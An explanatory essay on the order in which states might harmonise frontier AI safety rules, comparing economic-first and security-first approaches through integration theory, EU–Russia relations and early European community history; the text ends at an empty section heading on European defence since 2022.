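# The order in which states could harmonise frontier AI safety rules

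## What does it mean to harmonise frontier AI rules in stages?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because the boundary moves as the technology improves, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Its definition also includes AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human help.

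Governments regulate frontier AI in different ways. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the European Union's reliance on new legislation with a lighter American approach and a Chinese mixture of industry self-discipline and targeted rules. Harmonisation means making the rules of different states the same or equivalent. States cannot settle every subject at once, so they have to sequence them, which means choosing which to take up first and what must happen before they move to the next.

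### Why one state's rules affect other states

A handful of countries develop the most advanced models but cannot easily keep access to them inside their borders, as Klein and Patrick observed in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A company in California can serve users abroad over the internet. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and no later rule can recall the copies. Harms also cross borders. The World Internet Conference lists deepfake fraud and flaws in the software behind AI agents among the problems that can spread too fast for a single company or region to follow.

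Chips give some states another kind of influence. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies worldwide, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. By comparison, the dual-use (civilian and military) goods on the nuclear exporters' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The governments that host the chip companies can therefore use export controls to strongly influence who trains large models elsewhere. These controls are national rules requiring a licence to send goods, services or technology abroad.

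Washington has power over finished models too. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the shutdown of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, in June 2026 showed that the US government can switch off the most powerful systems overnight. A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-backed testing body. Frontier models from any country would eventually have to pass its tests before release on the American market, so a French or Chinese developer would have to meet an American rule or give up American customers.

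Companies respond to differences between states' rules. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that developers operate across several jurisdictions and that states with less regulation may gain a competitive edge, which could start a race to the bottom. A company's threat to move is limited because frontier training needs very large, visible and expensive data centres, which it cannot relocate quickly. It can, however, withhold a product from a strict market at once.

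Governments also fear falling behind. AI has both civilian and military uses, so a state that slows its developers risks losing income and military advantage. Roberts and colleagues argue that this fear undermines trust, above all between the United States and China. A common rule eases the fear only if each government believes that the others are keeping it, so much of the debate is about verification, meaning checks that the other parties can trust. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better checks could let the two countries cooperate on more subjects.

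### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and coordination

Suppose a British institute tests whether a new model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and the developer then wants to sell the model in Japan.

If the two countries have harmonised their rules, both require the same or an equivalent test with the same pass mark, so the British result also applies in Japan. Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's tests or certificates even though their rules differ. Japan might set a different test for its own developers and still admit the model on a British certificate. With looser coordination, the British institute shares its methods and findings, and the Japanese regulator considers them, may rerun the test, and makes its own decision.

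Mutual recognition comes in degrees. A trade-law glossary from the Organization of American States defines equivalence as accepting either another party's technical regulation or its procedure for checking compliance. A state can therefore trust a foreign laboratory to apply domestic rules, or it can trust the foreign rules as well, which requires more confidence. *International Regulatory Co-operation* (2013), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, found a general shift away from complete harmonisation towards flexible options of this sort. The OECD's study of mutual recognition drew its cases from the EU's internal market, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States.

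Most cooperation on frontier AI so far is coordination. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statements of shared aims, such as the one ministers from 27 nations and the EU signed in Seoul in 2024, from joint work, such as the American and British safety institutes' test of OpenAI's model o1. Neither obliges a state to accept another state's judgement of a model. The Paris Call of November 2026, a declaration by governments and AI companies, goes a little further. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). Common formats make foreign results easier to read, but each state still makes its own decision about the model.

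Going further is difficult in practice because tests do not yet agree with one another. The World Internet Conference warns that the same model may produce different conclusions under different benchmarks and risk categories. In its survey of 24 countries, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. That figure is a rough guide because the survey relied on public information and scored the three together. Tests also become outdated quickly, so *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) pairs mutual recognition with periodic review of the underlying standards.

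### The domains on which states could agree

A domain is a subject on which states can agree rules separately. Roberts and colleagues describe AI policy as a set of loosely connected problems, and see little reason why talks on autonomous weapons should proceed at the same pace as work on risk-management standards for businesses. Scholars of international relations use an older distinction that applies across domains. They call questions of survival and national security high politics, and economic and technical questions low politics.

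| Domain | What a common rule would require | Who gains | Who loses | Security sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) | Licences for advanced chips; registers of large data centres; notice of large training runs | States with secure chip supplies; states that fear secret training runs | States that the rule cuts off from chips; chip makers that lose sales | High |
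| Trade and market access | Entry for models and AI services that meet agreed conditions, without repeated approval | Exporters; users; states without testers of their own | Sheltered domestic developers; regulators that give up the last word | Medium, and high where foreign models run critical systems |
| Technical standards and testing | Shared definitions, test conditions and report formats | Developers selling in many markets; smaller regulators | Companies and states whose own methods lose out | Low for formats, high for tests of weapons-related skills |
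| Incident reporting | One definition of a serious incident; deadlines; a channel to other governments | States and companies that receive early warning | Developers that must disclose failures | Low to medium, depending on the detail |
| Protection of model weights | Minimum security against theft, with outside checks | Leading developers and their governments; likely victims of a stolen model | States that profit from theft; small developers that must pay for security | High for actual defences, lower for general standards |
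| Misuse in biology and cyberattack | Tests for dangerous assistance; safeguards before release | Nearly every state, as a possible target | Open-weight developers; legitimate researchers whom safeguards block | High |
| Military use | Limits on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear command | Civilians; states with weaker military AI | Armed forces that hold a lead | Very high |
| Limits on development | A cap or pause at an agreed level of capability or compute, with verification | States that fear loss of control or a rival's breakthrough | Leading developers and their governments | Very high |

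The ratings for testing, incident reporting and weights draw on Bucknall and colleagues, who asked whether cooperation between rivals would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. They judged shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations. However, they studied cooperation on research, and a binding rule can burden a state more than a joint project does. The other ratings are based on what a rule would require a state to reveal or give up.

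Most of these domains involve both high and low politics. In testing, a check for biased answers reveals almost nothing of military interest, but a check of skill in cyberattack may reveal what the testing state knows about attacking networks. The techniques that draw out a model's best performance can also make a rival's model more useful. The promise in Paris to publish "non-sensitive" results covers only part of the domain.

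Subjects also overlap. In September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on global technical standards that would cover AI systems able to improve themselves, as Rai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026). So talks that begin with standards could extend to limits on development.

### What states can put in order

Domains are one of three things that states can take in stages, and membership is another. A small group can agree first and admit others later, which Klein and Patrick think may be the only feasible course for some subjects. Leaders and ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published in September 2026. The call remained open to others, and the original signatories included neither the United States nor China.

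States can also deepen an obligation over time, from a declaration to voluntary standards and then to binding law with inspections. Shallow agreements are easier to reach, but they are also easier to neglect. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on its policy tools by 2023. The World Internet Conference found a similar gap in 2026. Of its 24 countries, 14 had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms, but only 7 had them for warning one another of risks and holding joint exercises.

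Plans usually combine these kinds of staging. Belfield would begin with national rules for large training runs, then have an international agency harmonise and monitor them, and finally bar chip exports to states without certified rules. The dispute over sequencing is mainly about which domains to harmonise first, but the answer can depend on membership and depth. Ten allies may be able to start work on a subject that the United States and China cannot, and states may be able to agree on a declaration even when they cannot agree on a treaty.

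### Why the order matters

The order of agreements matters because each one can affect the next. An early agreement often brings an office, a budget and staff who know the subject. Belfield expects such structures to generate their own pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards, though for frontier AI this is still a forecast. An agency that already compares test results could probably take on inspections faster than a new body could, but it might equally stay within its first remit.

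Early rules also give companies reasons to lobby. A developer that has paid for an expensive test has a reason to want its rivals to pay too, while one with an exemption will defend it. Tallberg and colleagues expected the rules then under negotiation to affect the distribution of power and economic value for years. Standard-setting offers some evidence for this. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese actors promoted standards in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A trade agreement that favours international standards then gave those actors a pretext for imposing the standards on foreign companies in China. Bucknall and colleagues treat such misuse as the exception.

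Early rules also set precedents. Belfield records that by 2024 an American executive order (since revoked), the EU's AI Act and a draft Chinese law had all tied extra scrutiny to the amount of computation used in training. Once several states build on the same measure, a later negotiator who prefers a different one has to persuade all of them to change.

Belfield's plan uses access to advanced chips as the reward for accepting oversight. A government that has already granted that access without conditions has less to offer when it later asks for inspections. But withholding chips can hinder cooperation. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said that American export controls damaged the prospects for cooperation on governance.

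Negotiations are slow, and they take up officials' time that could go to other treaties. The international regime for nuclear energy took decades to build. If a first agreement on AI takes even five years, the models a second must cover may be very different from those that prompted the talks.

Governments do not usually plan the order in which they harmonise rules. Cooperation on regulation has mostly "followed a path of least resistance", in the OECD's words, with little overall strategy. The easiest subject may be a good place to start, but the ease of agreeing on it does not show that further harmonisation will follow.

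### Economics first or security first

Under an economic-first order, states begin where they expect material gains, with chips, data centres, market access and product standards, and leave security-sensitive subjects for later. Supporters expect shared institutions and profits to create pressure for cooperation elsewhere, which integration theorists call spillover. They doubt that rivals who share nothing else will open their most advanced laboratories to one another. Under a security-first order, states begin with the dangers that threaten them most, before or without economic integration. Supporters of this order argue that the worst risks may arrive before trade has built any trust, and that economic agreements tend to exempt defence. Some add that chips and trade in AI are already security questions, so starting with them would not be easy. Much of the disagreement is therefore about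 whether economic cooperation has led to security cooperation before, and whether compute can still be treated as a mainly economic subject.

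## Why might cooperation on the economy lead to cooperation on security?

The case for starting with economics comes from theories of how separate states come to govern together. David Mitrany developed the oldest of these, functionalism. In *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, Schmitter (2002) summarises Mitrany's model as a sequence. Experts from different countries work together on a growing set of common problems. The people who benefit gradually become loyal to the organisations that serve them, which makes further cooperation easier. Eventually those loyalties outweigh loyalty to national governments. Mitrany thought an organisation's task should determine its form, and he did not confine membership to one region. On that view, a body for data centres could have different members from a body that tests AI models.

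Mitrany's theory relied on a change in popular support. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the American political scientists Ernst Haas and Leon Lindberg developed neofunctionalism, which relies instead on the interests of companies, unions and officials. Haas's *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) examined the European Coal and Steel Community, and Lindberg's 1963 book examined the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU. According to Niemann and Schmitter's *Neofunctionalism* (2009), Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors in several countries shift their loyalties, expectations and activities toward a new centre. Lindberg's definition was more cautious and left out loyalty and any end point.

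This theory is attractive for frontier AI because governments can start with little commitment. They do not have to trust one another on military matters or agree on a final goal. They make one limited bargain because it benefits them, often under a deadline and with a poor idea of the consequences, and then face problems that only a further bargain will solve. A government that would refuse foreign inspectors today might accept them after ten years of joint work that its companies have come to depend on.

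### Three kinds of spillover

Haas wrote of an "expansive logic of sector integration". Later scholars divided this spillover into functional, political and cultivated types, according to who or what pushes integration from one sector into others.

Functional spillover occurs when an agreement in one area cannot work properly without cooperation in another. A common market in coal and steel, for example, needs common transport rules so that raw materials can reach the mills. A later case, the European single market, came closer to security. Governments promised free movement of people across internal borders, but a state that stops checking travellers from its neighbour depends on the neighbour's checks at the outer frontier. They therefore took up common visa rules, asylum policy and police cooperation. This is good evidence that a market project can lead states to share security work, although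 the work concerned borders and policing, not armies. Niemann and Schmitter add that belief mattered as much as necessity. Internal borders had always been easy to cross, so removing the checks may have changed less than officials supposed, but nearly all the governments accepted that free movement required these measures and acted accordingly.

Political spillover begins when people conclude that their own government can no longer solve their problems. Haas concentrated on business associations, trade unions and political parties. Once an industry operates under common rules, its associations move part of their lobbying to the new central institutions, and those that benefit ask for more common rules. In the 1980s the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of business leaders, pressed for the single market because one set of rules suited its members better than twelve. Lindberg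 paid more attention to civil servants. Joint committees brought thousands of national officials into regular contact, and he expected them to get used to solving problems together.

Cultivated spillover is the work of a common institution's own staff. Officials at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had an interest in a wider mandate. They could time their proposals well, build alliances with companies and ministries, and arrange package deals in which each government gave way on one subject and gained on another. Haas contrasted this with ordinary diplomacy, in which governments tend to agree only to what the least willing of them will accept.

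These pressures usually work together. When two sets of rules leave a gap between them, companies can complain, which gives the Commission a reason to propose a remedy. The number of possible gaps also grows faster than the number of subjects under common rules. The political scientist Paul Pierson noted that four subjects have six possible connections between them, while eight have 28. (For *n* subjects the number is *n*(*n* − 1)/2.) The eight AI domains listed earlier would make 28 pairs, though many may put no real pressure on governments.

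### The conditions for spillover

Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. In 1958 he expected a European political community before the end of the EEC's 12-year transitional period. Neofunctionalists dropped such forecasts in the early 1960s. For decades afterwards, critics still attacked the idea of automatic progress, especially intergovernmentalists, who think the leading governments stay in control. Niemann and Schmitter concede that the early theory never properly specified when spillover would occur, and their own work tries to do so.

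Some of the conditions concern the subject on which states first cooperate. Lindberg held that the common institution's task must depend on other subjects, and that member states must be willing to continue. Niemann and Schmitter add that governments must care a great deal about the original goal and see a strong link between it and the next step. A common template for describing AI models might meet neither condition. It would be useful, but developers could fill it in for decades without any further agreement.

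Governments can also refuse a first step because they foresee the next one. During the 1996–97 negotiations on the EU's Treaty of Amsterdam, several governments saw advantages in letting the EU negotiate trade in services as a bloc. They refused, partly because some feared that the Commission would use the new power to open up services markets inside the Union. Spillover therefore occurs only if governments overlook the later consequences or value the immediate gain enough to accept them. Overlooking them will be hard in AI, because Belfield and others have already published the sequences they prefer, so a first agreement would have to be valuable enough for governments to accept it knowing what could follow.

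Companies campaign for common rules when the gains are large and easy to see and they have had time to learn how the common institution works. They took little part in the Amsterdam talks on services because the rules were so complicated that few could tell what they would gain. Officials need time and mutual trust to develop habits of cooperation, and those habits weaken when a subject becomes politically controversial.

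When neofunctionalists compared Europe with other regions, they noticed that Europe had advantages they had taken for granted. According to Schmitter, all the members were democracies, their citizens could organise freely across borders, and another international organisation handled the region's external security. In Central and Latin America in the 1960s, he found the pressures too weak to advance integration. The condition about external security is a problem for supporters of putting the economy first. It suggests that Western European states could concentrate on their economies partly because they had already arranged their defence through another organisation.

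### What can happen instead

Schmitter's *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970) describes several other strategies that governments may adopt when cooperation disappoints them. The strategies differ in scope (the range of subjects that states decide jointly) and level (the authority of the joint institution). The table applies the definitions from Stumpf's *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (2010) to an imaginary international body that collects reports on data centres.

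| Strategy | Scope | Level | What it could look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Higher | The body takes on model testing and gains the power to require tests |
| Spill-around | Wider | About the same | States create separate bodies for tests, incidents and chips, none of which can bind them |
| Build-up | About the same | Higher | The body may now inspect data centres but takes on no new subject |
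| Retrenchment | Narrower | Higher | States drop some kinds of report and make more of the remaining decisions jointly |
| Muddle-about | Wider, in discussion | Lower | Officials debate every AI risk while their decisions lose force |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Lower | Members stop reporting and return to national rules |
| Encapsulation | About the same | About the same | The body goes on collecting reports with small adjustments |

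Schmitter considers encapsulation the most likely result. Most international organisations settle into providing a useful service to a satisfied group of clients, and stop long before reaching questions of national survival. Schmitter expects spillover to become the usual response to trouble only in the few regions whose institutions survive several early crises.

Governments reconsider their strategy when they are dissatisfied with an agreement. Those that feel they get a fair return have no reason to change course. Moderately dissatisfied governments may widen the agreement or strengthen the institution, while severely dissatisfied ones may withdraw. A data-centre register that worked well could therefore satisfy every government without leading to further cooperation.

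### A possible chain from data centres to military use

Few works explicitly apply integration theory to frontier AI. In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues observed that political scientists had paid more attention to the uses of AI than to the emerging structure of its global regulation. The links between AI domains are therefore easier to examine through a hypothetical case than through actual events.

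Ten allied states might start, for economic reasons, by asking data-centre operators for the same report on chips, electricity use and ownership. Operators want to fill in one form instead of ten, investors want comparable figures, and governments want to plan their electricity grids.

**From reports to a compute threshold.** A list of buildings and chips does not show which training runs might produce a frontier model. Officials who want to use the reports for safety would need a common compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer must notify the authorities. Cloud companies that work in several of the states would prefer a single threshold to a different one in each state, while developers just above the proposed threshold would lobby to raise it. Cooperation could stop at this step if governments want the register only for energy planning, or if they cannot agree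 on how to count a training run spread across several countries.

**From a threshold to common tests.** The threshold identifies large models but doesn't show whether they are dangerous. If each state adds its own test, a developer has to pass ten tests. Large developers, testing companies and the smaller states that have no testing institute would press for a common one. States could share ordinary reliability tests fairly easily. Tests of cyberattack skill are more sensitive, so governments might keep those tests private but agree on common report formats.

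Common tests could lead states to share incident reports, because some faults appear only after release. When a model that passed the common test fails badly in one state, the other nine have an immediate reason to want the details. Hospitals, banks and insurers would support a duty to report, and test designers would want the reports so they could improve the tests. Developers would resist if the information could reach courts or competitors. Governments may also hide incidents that involve their own agencies, and once one does, the others have less reason to be open.

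Cooperation on incidents could lead to cooperation on protecting model weights, because some incidents would be thefts of weights. A thief can run a stolen model without following testing or reporting rules, so a single badly defended laboratory could undermine the rules of all ten states. Developers that already pay for strong defences would want their competitors to bear the same cost, and national cybersecurity agencies would probably back them. Small developers would object to the expense. States might agree only on general standards, because a detailed description of a laboratory's defences would help an attacker.

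**From weights to military use.** There is still a functional argument for this step. If armed forces use the same models as civilian customers, an untested or poorly protected military copy leaves a gap in the civilian rules. But hardly any company would make money from common limits on military AI, and some would lose contracts. The most likely lobbyists for such limits are humanitarian organisations, scientists and states with weaker armed forces. Defence ministries could welcome common rules on protecting weights, which keep models away from their enemies, but still reject any rule on how they use models.

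The economic pressure is therefore strongest near the beginning. Up to incident reporting, most steps save somebody money and require states to share more information. Protecting weights, by contrast, is meant to keep information from outsiders. It could bring the ten allies closer together while making it harder for them to admit a rival. The length of the chain is also a problem. Even if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting from data-centre reports to military use would be only about 33%.

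### What international documents suggest

*Moving beyond competition*, a 2024 University of Cambridge policy paper by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, is more optimistic about gradual cooperation. The researchers collected 714 policy documents dating from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and 63 from the UN. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand, and mapped the themes as a network to see which ones connected several organisations.

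One proposal is for states to start with five domains: agriculture, education, health care, environmental policy and cybersecurity. Its proponents think states can cooperate on these while protecting sensitive interests. Early successes would then build trust, working relationships and procedures that states could use in harder areas.

The study's five domains do not include compute. An economic-first order for frontier AI usually begins with chips and data centres, so the study offers little support for that starting point. Most of the domains concern uses of AI, such as advising farmers or analysing patient data, and states could cooperate on them for years without addressing the most capable models. Cybersecurity is the exception, but it is hard to argue that it has little security sensitivity.

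The documents are also a weak guide to what states will do. Two organisations can both write about health care without exchanging any data, and a government can endorse "consensus-based international standards" while restricting exports. Turobov and colleagues recorded a marked rise in export restrictions in the WTO documents from 2022 to 2024. In addition, NATO and the OECD, neither of which includes China, supplied 508 of the 714 documents (71%), so much of the agreement the researchers found is among countries that already cooperate.

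The study also did not follow any group of states as they moved from an easy subject to a hard one, so the claim that success builds trust is still a prediction. This claim conflicts with Schmitter's account, in which governments that are content with an agreement tend to leave it alone.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026), a follow-up published in July 2026, partly addresses the complaint about selection. It covers 1,041 documents from a wider group that includes the African Union, the G20 and two Asia-Pacific organisations, ASEAN and APEC. China belongs to both APEC and the G20. Turobov found that these bodies pursue similar aims by different methods. To make AI decisions transparent, for instance, APEC emphasises human authorisation before a system goes into use, whereas ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov calls this functional equivalence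 and argues that states should accept one another's methods if they give similar protection, which is close to mutual recognition. The follow-up recommends the same five domains as before.

Turobov sees an advantage in having many organisations and no central authority, because when politics blocks one channel, the others stay open. This arrangement looks much like spill-around. It may well be more durable than a single institution, but it leaves nobody with the authority to turn cooperation on health care or farming into cooperation on frontier models.

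### The objection from EU–Russia relations

The EU and Russia had extensive economic ties and still became adversaries. They agreed on a strategic partnership in 2003, and the EU held more top-level meetings with Russia than with any other country. Trade grew rapidly until the financial crisis of 2008. None of this prevented the confrontation over Ukraine that began in late 2013, or Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014.

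*Not on speaking terms, but business as usual* (Casier, 2020) examined relations between the EU and Russia after the crisis. The EU's imports from Russia fell by 25% in 2015 but rose by 22% in 2017, and total trade returned to roughly its pre-crisis level. Russia supplied 39.9% of the EU's imported natural gas in 2016, up from about a third before the crisis. Student exchanges also continued. Yet this revival of cooperation in low politics did not improve relations in high politics. The strategic partnership remained suspended, and the EU renewed its sanctions every six months.

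Casier explains this with construal-level theory, an idea from social psychology that people think concretely about things close to their own experience and abstractly about distant things. A gas trader deals with a particular buyer over a specific contract, while a president judges another state's long-term intentions, mostly through general beliefs about what kind of state it is. The trader's good experience does little to change the president's beliefs.

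Likewise, conflict spread to trade only where governments deliberately imposed sanctions, and other trade carried on. But politicians can turn an economic issue into a security issue. Energy was mostly a commercial matter until Russia cut gas supplies in 2006 and 2009, when several EU members began to treat it as a question of security. Economic ties can even add to mistrust. Casier cites Krickovic's argument that the EU's efforts to buy less Russian energy, and Russia's efforts to find other customers, each made the other side feel less secure.

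*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs at or above human level across many fields. Max distinguishes commercial systems from those that states develop for defence and intelligence, and predicts a "fragmented coexistence" between them. Engineers and regulators could agree on standards for commercial models while military programmes remain secret and competitive. Armed forces would adopt companies' techniques without gaining the trust that companies and regulators had built up. If so, harmonisation in the chain that starts with data centres might get no further than incident reporting.

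Max's paper is a conceptual argument without new data, and its main analogy is out of date. In 2025, Max still presented the mix of trade and hostility that Casier had described in 2020 as stable. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the sanctions and gas cuts that followed ended much of the trade. The invasion supports Casier's conclusion that commerce had not softened the conflict over security, but it counts against the idea that commerce can continue regardless of such a conflict. An economic agreement on AI between rivals might therefore fail to produce any cooperation on security, and then collapse when relations get worse.

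### The neofunctionalist reply

A neofunctionalist can answer that the EU and Russia never met the conditions for spillover. They had summits, contracts and exchange programmes, but no supranational institution with its own authority above the governments. Nobody had the job of turning a shared problem into a proposal and finding a compromise that both sides could accept. Casier instead describes institutions on opposing sides, with NATO and the EU's Eastern Partnership on one and Russian-led security and economic organisations on the other. Russia was also not a democracy in which companies and associations could freely press for closer ties. And no outside organisation took care of security between the two, since they were in conflict over security itself.

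This defence is reasonable, but a theory that can blame every failure on a missing condition is hard to refute. If missing conditions explain why trade did not bring the EU and Russia closer on security, there is little reason to expect a better result on AI between the United States and China. The two countries are military rivals, China's one-party system leaves little room for independent lobbying, and no institution has authority over both.

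The theory is more plausible for a group of allies such as the EU members, Britain, Canada and Japan. They are democracies, their companies can lobby across borders, and they already rely on alliances for much of their defence. But they lack a common institution for frontier AI that can propose rules and hold members to them. The European Commission has such powers, but only inside the EU. Elsewhere, most cooperation is still loose coordination, and Schmitter expects joint bodies with so little authority to have few later effects, even if their services are useful.

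## Why did European integration stop short of defence?

Western Europe met more of the conditions for spillover than any other region, and its common institutions had legal authority over governments from the start. If economic cooperation leads to security cooperation anywhere, it should have done so there. EU members now share a market, a court and, in most cases, a currency, yet each still commands its own armed forces. However, the history fits neither school well, because the first economic community had a security purpose and governments tried to create a common army years before they agreed on a general common market.

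### Coal and steel as a security measure

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany place their coal and steel production under a common High Authority, whose decisions would bind both. Armies needed steel, which was made using coal, so a government that shared control of both would find it hard to prepare for war against its partner. According to the *Schuman Declaration*, the plan would make a Franco-German war "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

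The Allies had supervised German heavy industry during the occupation, but by 1949 it was clear that the United States meant to restore a sovereign Germany largely free of such control, which left France little time to act. Germany's neighbours feared both a new German war machine and a shortage of the coal and steel they needed for rebuilding, as Alter and Steinberg (2007) explain in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*. French steelmakers also wanted German coal on good terms, so the economic and security motives were hard to separate.

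Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. The members of the Community's High Authority swore to serve the general interest and not their own countries, as CVCE's *The signing of the ECSC Treaty* records. The High Authority could fine companies, prohibit some investments and block mergers. It could set production quotas if the governments declared a "manifest crisis". Jean Monnet, the French planner who drafted the scheme, had wanted the High Authority to be more independent, but the Dutch insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it.

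Supporters of an economic-first order point out that governments began this agreement with production and prices and left armies alone. Supporters of a security-first order point to the motive, since Alter and Steinberg doubt that the six would have negotiated a common market in coal and steel without the fear of German dominance. Both are right, because states can choose an economic domain for security reasons when joint control of it limits what a neighbour could do in a war.

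### What the High Authority did in practice

The common market in coal opened in February 1953, but this was mostly symbolic because no tariffs or quotas protected national markets at the time. The real barriers were subsidies, cartels, price controls and discriminatory railway rates, and governments kept most of them. France kept controlling domestic steel prices in breach of the treaty. Italy kept its exceptions beyond the five years it had negotiated. Efforts to break up Germany's large steel companies had ended by 1958.

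The treaty required companies to publish their prices and keep to them. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not and decided to tolerate deviations of up to 2.5%. French and Italian steelmakers challenged the decision, and the Community's Court of Justice ruled it illegal. Alter and Steinberg find it ironic that the High Authority was the only party the Court truly held to the rules.

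A more serious test came in 1959, when Europe had too much coal and prices were falling. The High Authority asked the governments to declare a manifest crisis. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands wanted its help, but Germany, France and Italy refused. The governments first declared a manifest crisis in 1981, for steel, and the resulting quotas covered about 80% of steel products. By then, years of costly national rescues had failed, and the governments were glad to let officials in Brussels take the blame for closing plants. The treaty was also due to expire in 2002, so the governments could grant strong powers without making them permanent. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, they refused to use those powers.

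Haas, writing in the 1950s, saw signs in the Community's first years that political integration was under way. He expected coal and steel to bring a shift of loyalties and spillover, but Alter and Steinberg find neither, and the longer record supports them. Even the successful intervention of the 1980s did not lead governments to hand over more of their industrial policy.

The Community still reassured Germany's neighbours while German industry recovered, and its treaty became a template for later ones. The treaty also introduced the procedure by which national courts refer questions to the European Court, which became very important to EU law. Neofunctionalists had expected the first institution to lead to others by succeeding, but the High Authority's weakness may also have helped. Governments had seen that they could control a supranational body, which perhaps made them more willing to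 create another.

### The European army that France proposed and rejected

The Korean War began in June 1950 and made West German rearmament seem urgent. That October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army in which German soldiers could serve without Germany regaining an army of its own. The six coal and steel states signed a treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. ALCIDE (2025), a group of scholars and policymakers who want to revive the treaty, says it provided for a common army, a shared budget and supranational institutions connected to NATO.

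Robert Schütze's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) shows that the drafters closely followed the coal and steel treaty. The defence community would have had a supranational Commissariat resembling the coal and steel community's High Authority, and the two communities would have shared an assembly and a court. In wartime, though, NATO's supreme commander would have taken full control of the European forces. A treaty signed the day before the defence treaty made the end of the Allied occupation of West Germany depend on the defence treaty's ratification.

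Neofunctionalists cannot easily explain this army as a product of spillover. Pleven proposed it only five months after Schuman's declaration, before the coal and steel treaty existed and more than two years before the coal market opened. He was responding to a military threat, so the plan's failure is a problem for the security-first school, which expects the gravest dangers to produce agreement.

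Four of the six states ratified the treaty. Italy waited for France, where one prime minister after another put off the vote. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that killed the treaty. If 28 deputies had switched sides, the motion would have failed.

The historian Emmanuel Mourlon-Druol gives three reasons for the result. The danger seemed to have receded, since Stalin had died in March 1953 and the fighting in Korea had stopped that July. Opponents of the army had gained ground in the French elections of June 1951, and some had entered government. The treaty had also become harder to accept in France, because German negotiators had removed the clauses in Pleven's plan that discriminated against their country.

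CVCE's *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* says that French defeats in Indochina made the nationalist right afraid of weakening the national army. Many deputies disliked joining without Britain, and American pressure to ratify irritated them. Communists and Gaullists, who agreed on little else, both saw the treaty as a surrender of sovereignty. According to Time's *France: The Assassination*, Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France asked the other five signatories for changes, did not get them, and abstained with his cabinet.

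West Germany still rearmed after the vote. In October 1954 the six and Britain agreed to form the Western European Union, a looser defence organisation that left armies under national command, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. As Mourlon-Druol points out, this gave Germany more military independence than the rejected treaty would have allowed.

Western Europe was already cooperating on security through NATO in 1949, two years before the coal and steel treaty. But governments refused to put their soldiers under a common authority. A security-first order therefore looks more realistic if its aim is an alliance in which states keep their own forces than if its aim is a common institution that commands them.

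### The return to economics

The foreign ministers of the six met at Messina in June 1955. In their *Resolution adopted by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the Member States* (1955), they decided that the next step in building Europe should "first of all be taken in the economic field", and called for a common market and the gradual harmonisation of social policies. A committee under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, reported in April 1956, and the six signed two treaties in Rome on 25 March 1957. The economic-first order that later writers recommend was partly a second choice, made after the more ambitious plan had failed.

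One of the Rome treaties created the EEC, which covered far more than coal and steel but had weaker institutions. Schmitter's terms for this are a rise in scope and a fall in the level of authority. The High Authority could fine companies and withhold payments from governments that broke the rules, whereas the new Commission could only ask a court to rule that a government had failed to meet its obligations.

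The other treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, which is the closest early parallel to a common regime for frontier AI because it dealt with a dual-use technology. Euratom set up a common market in nuclear materials and equipment, let specialists work in any member state and gave the Community ownership of the most sensitive civilian materials. It also had inspectors, but the treaty exempted material that a state was processing for defence or holding at a military site from inspection. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 while it was a member, and for decades the common civilian rules coexisted with its weapons programme without extending to it.

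### European defence since 2022

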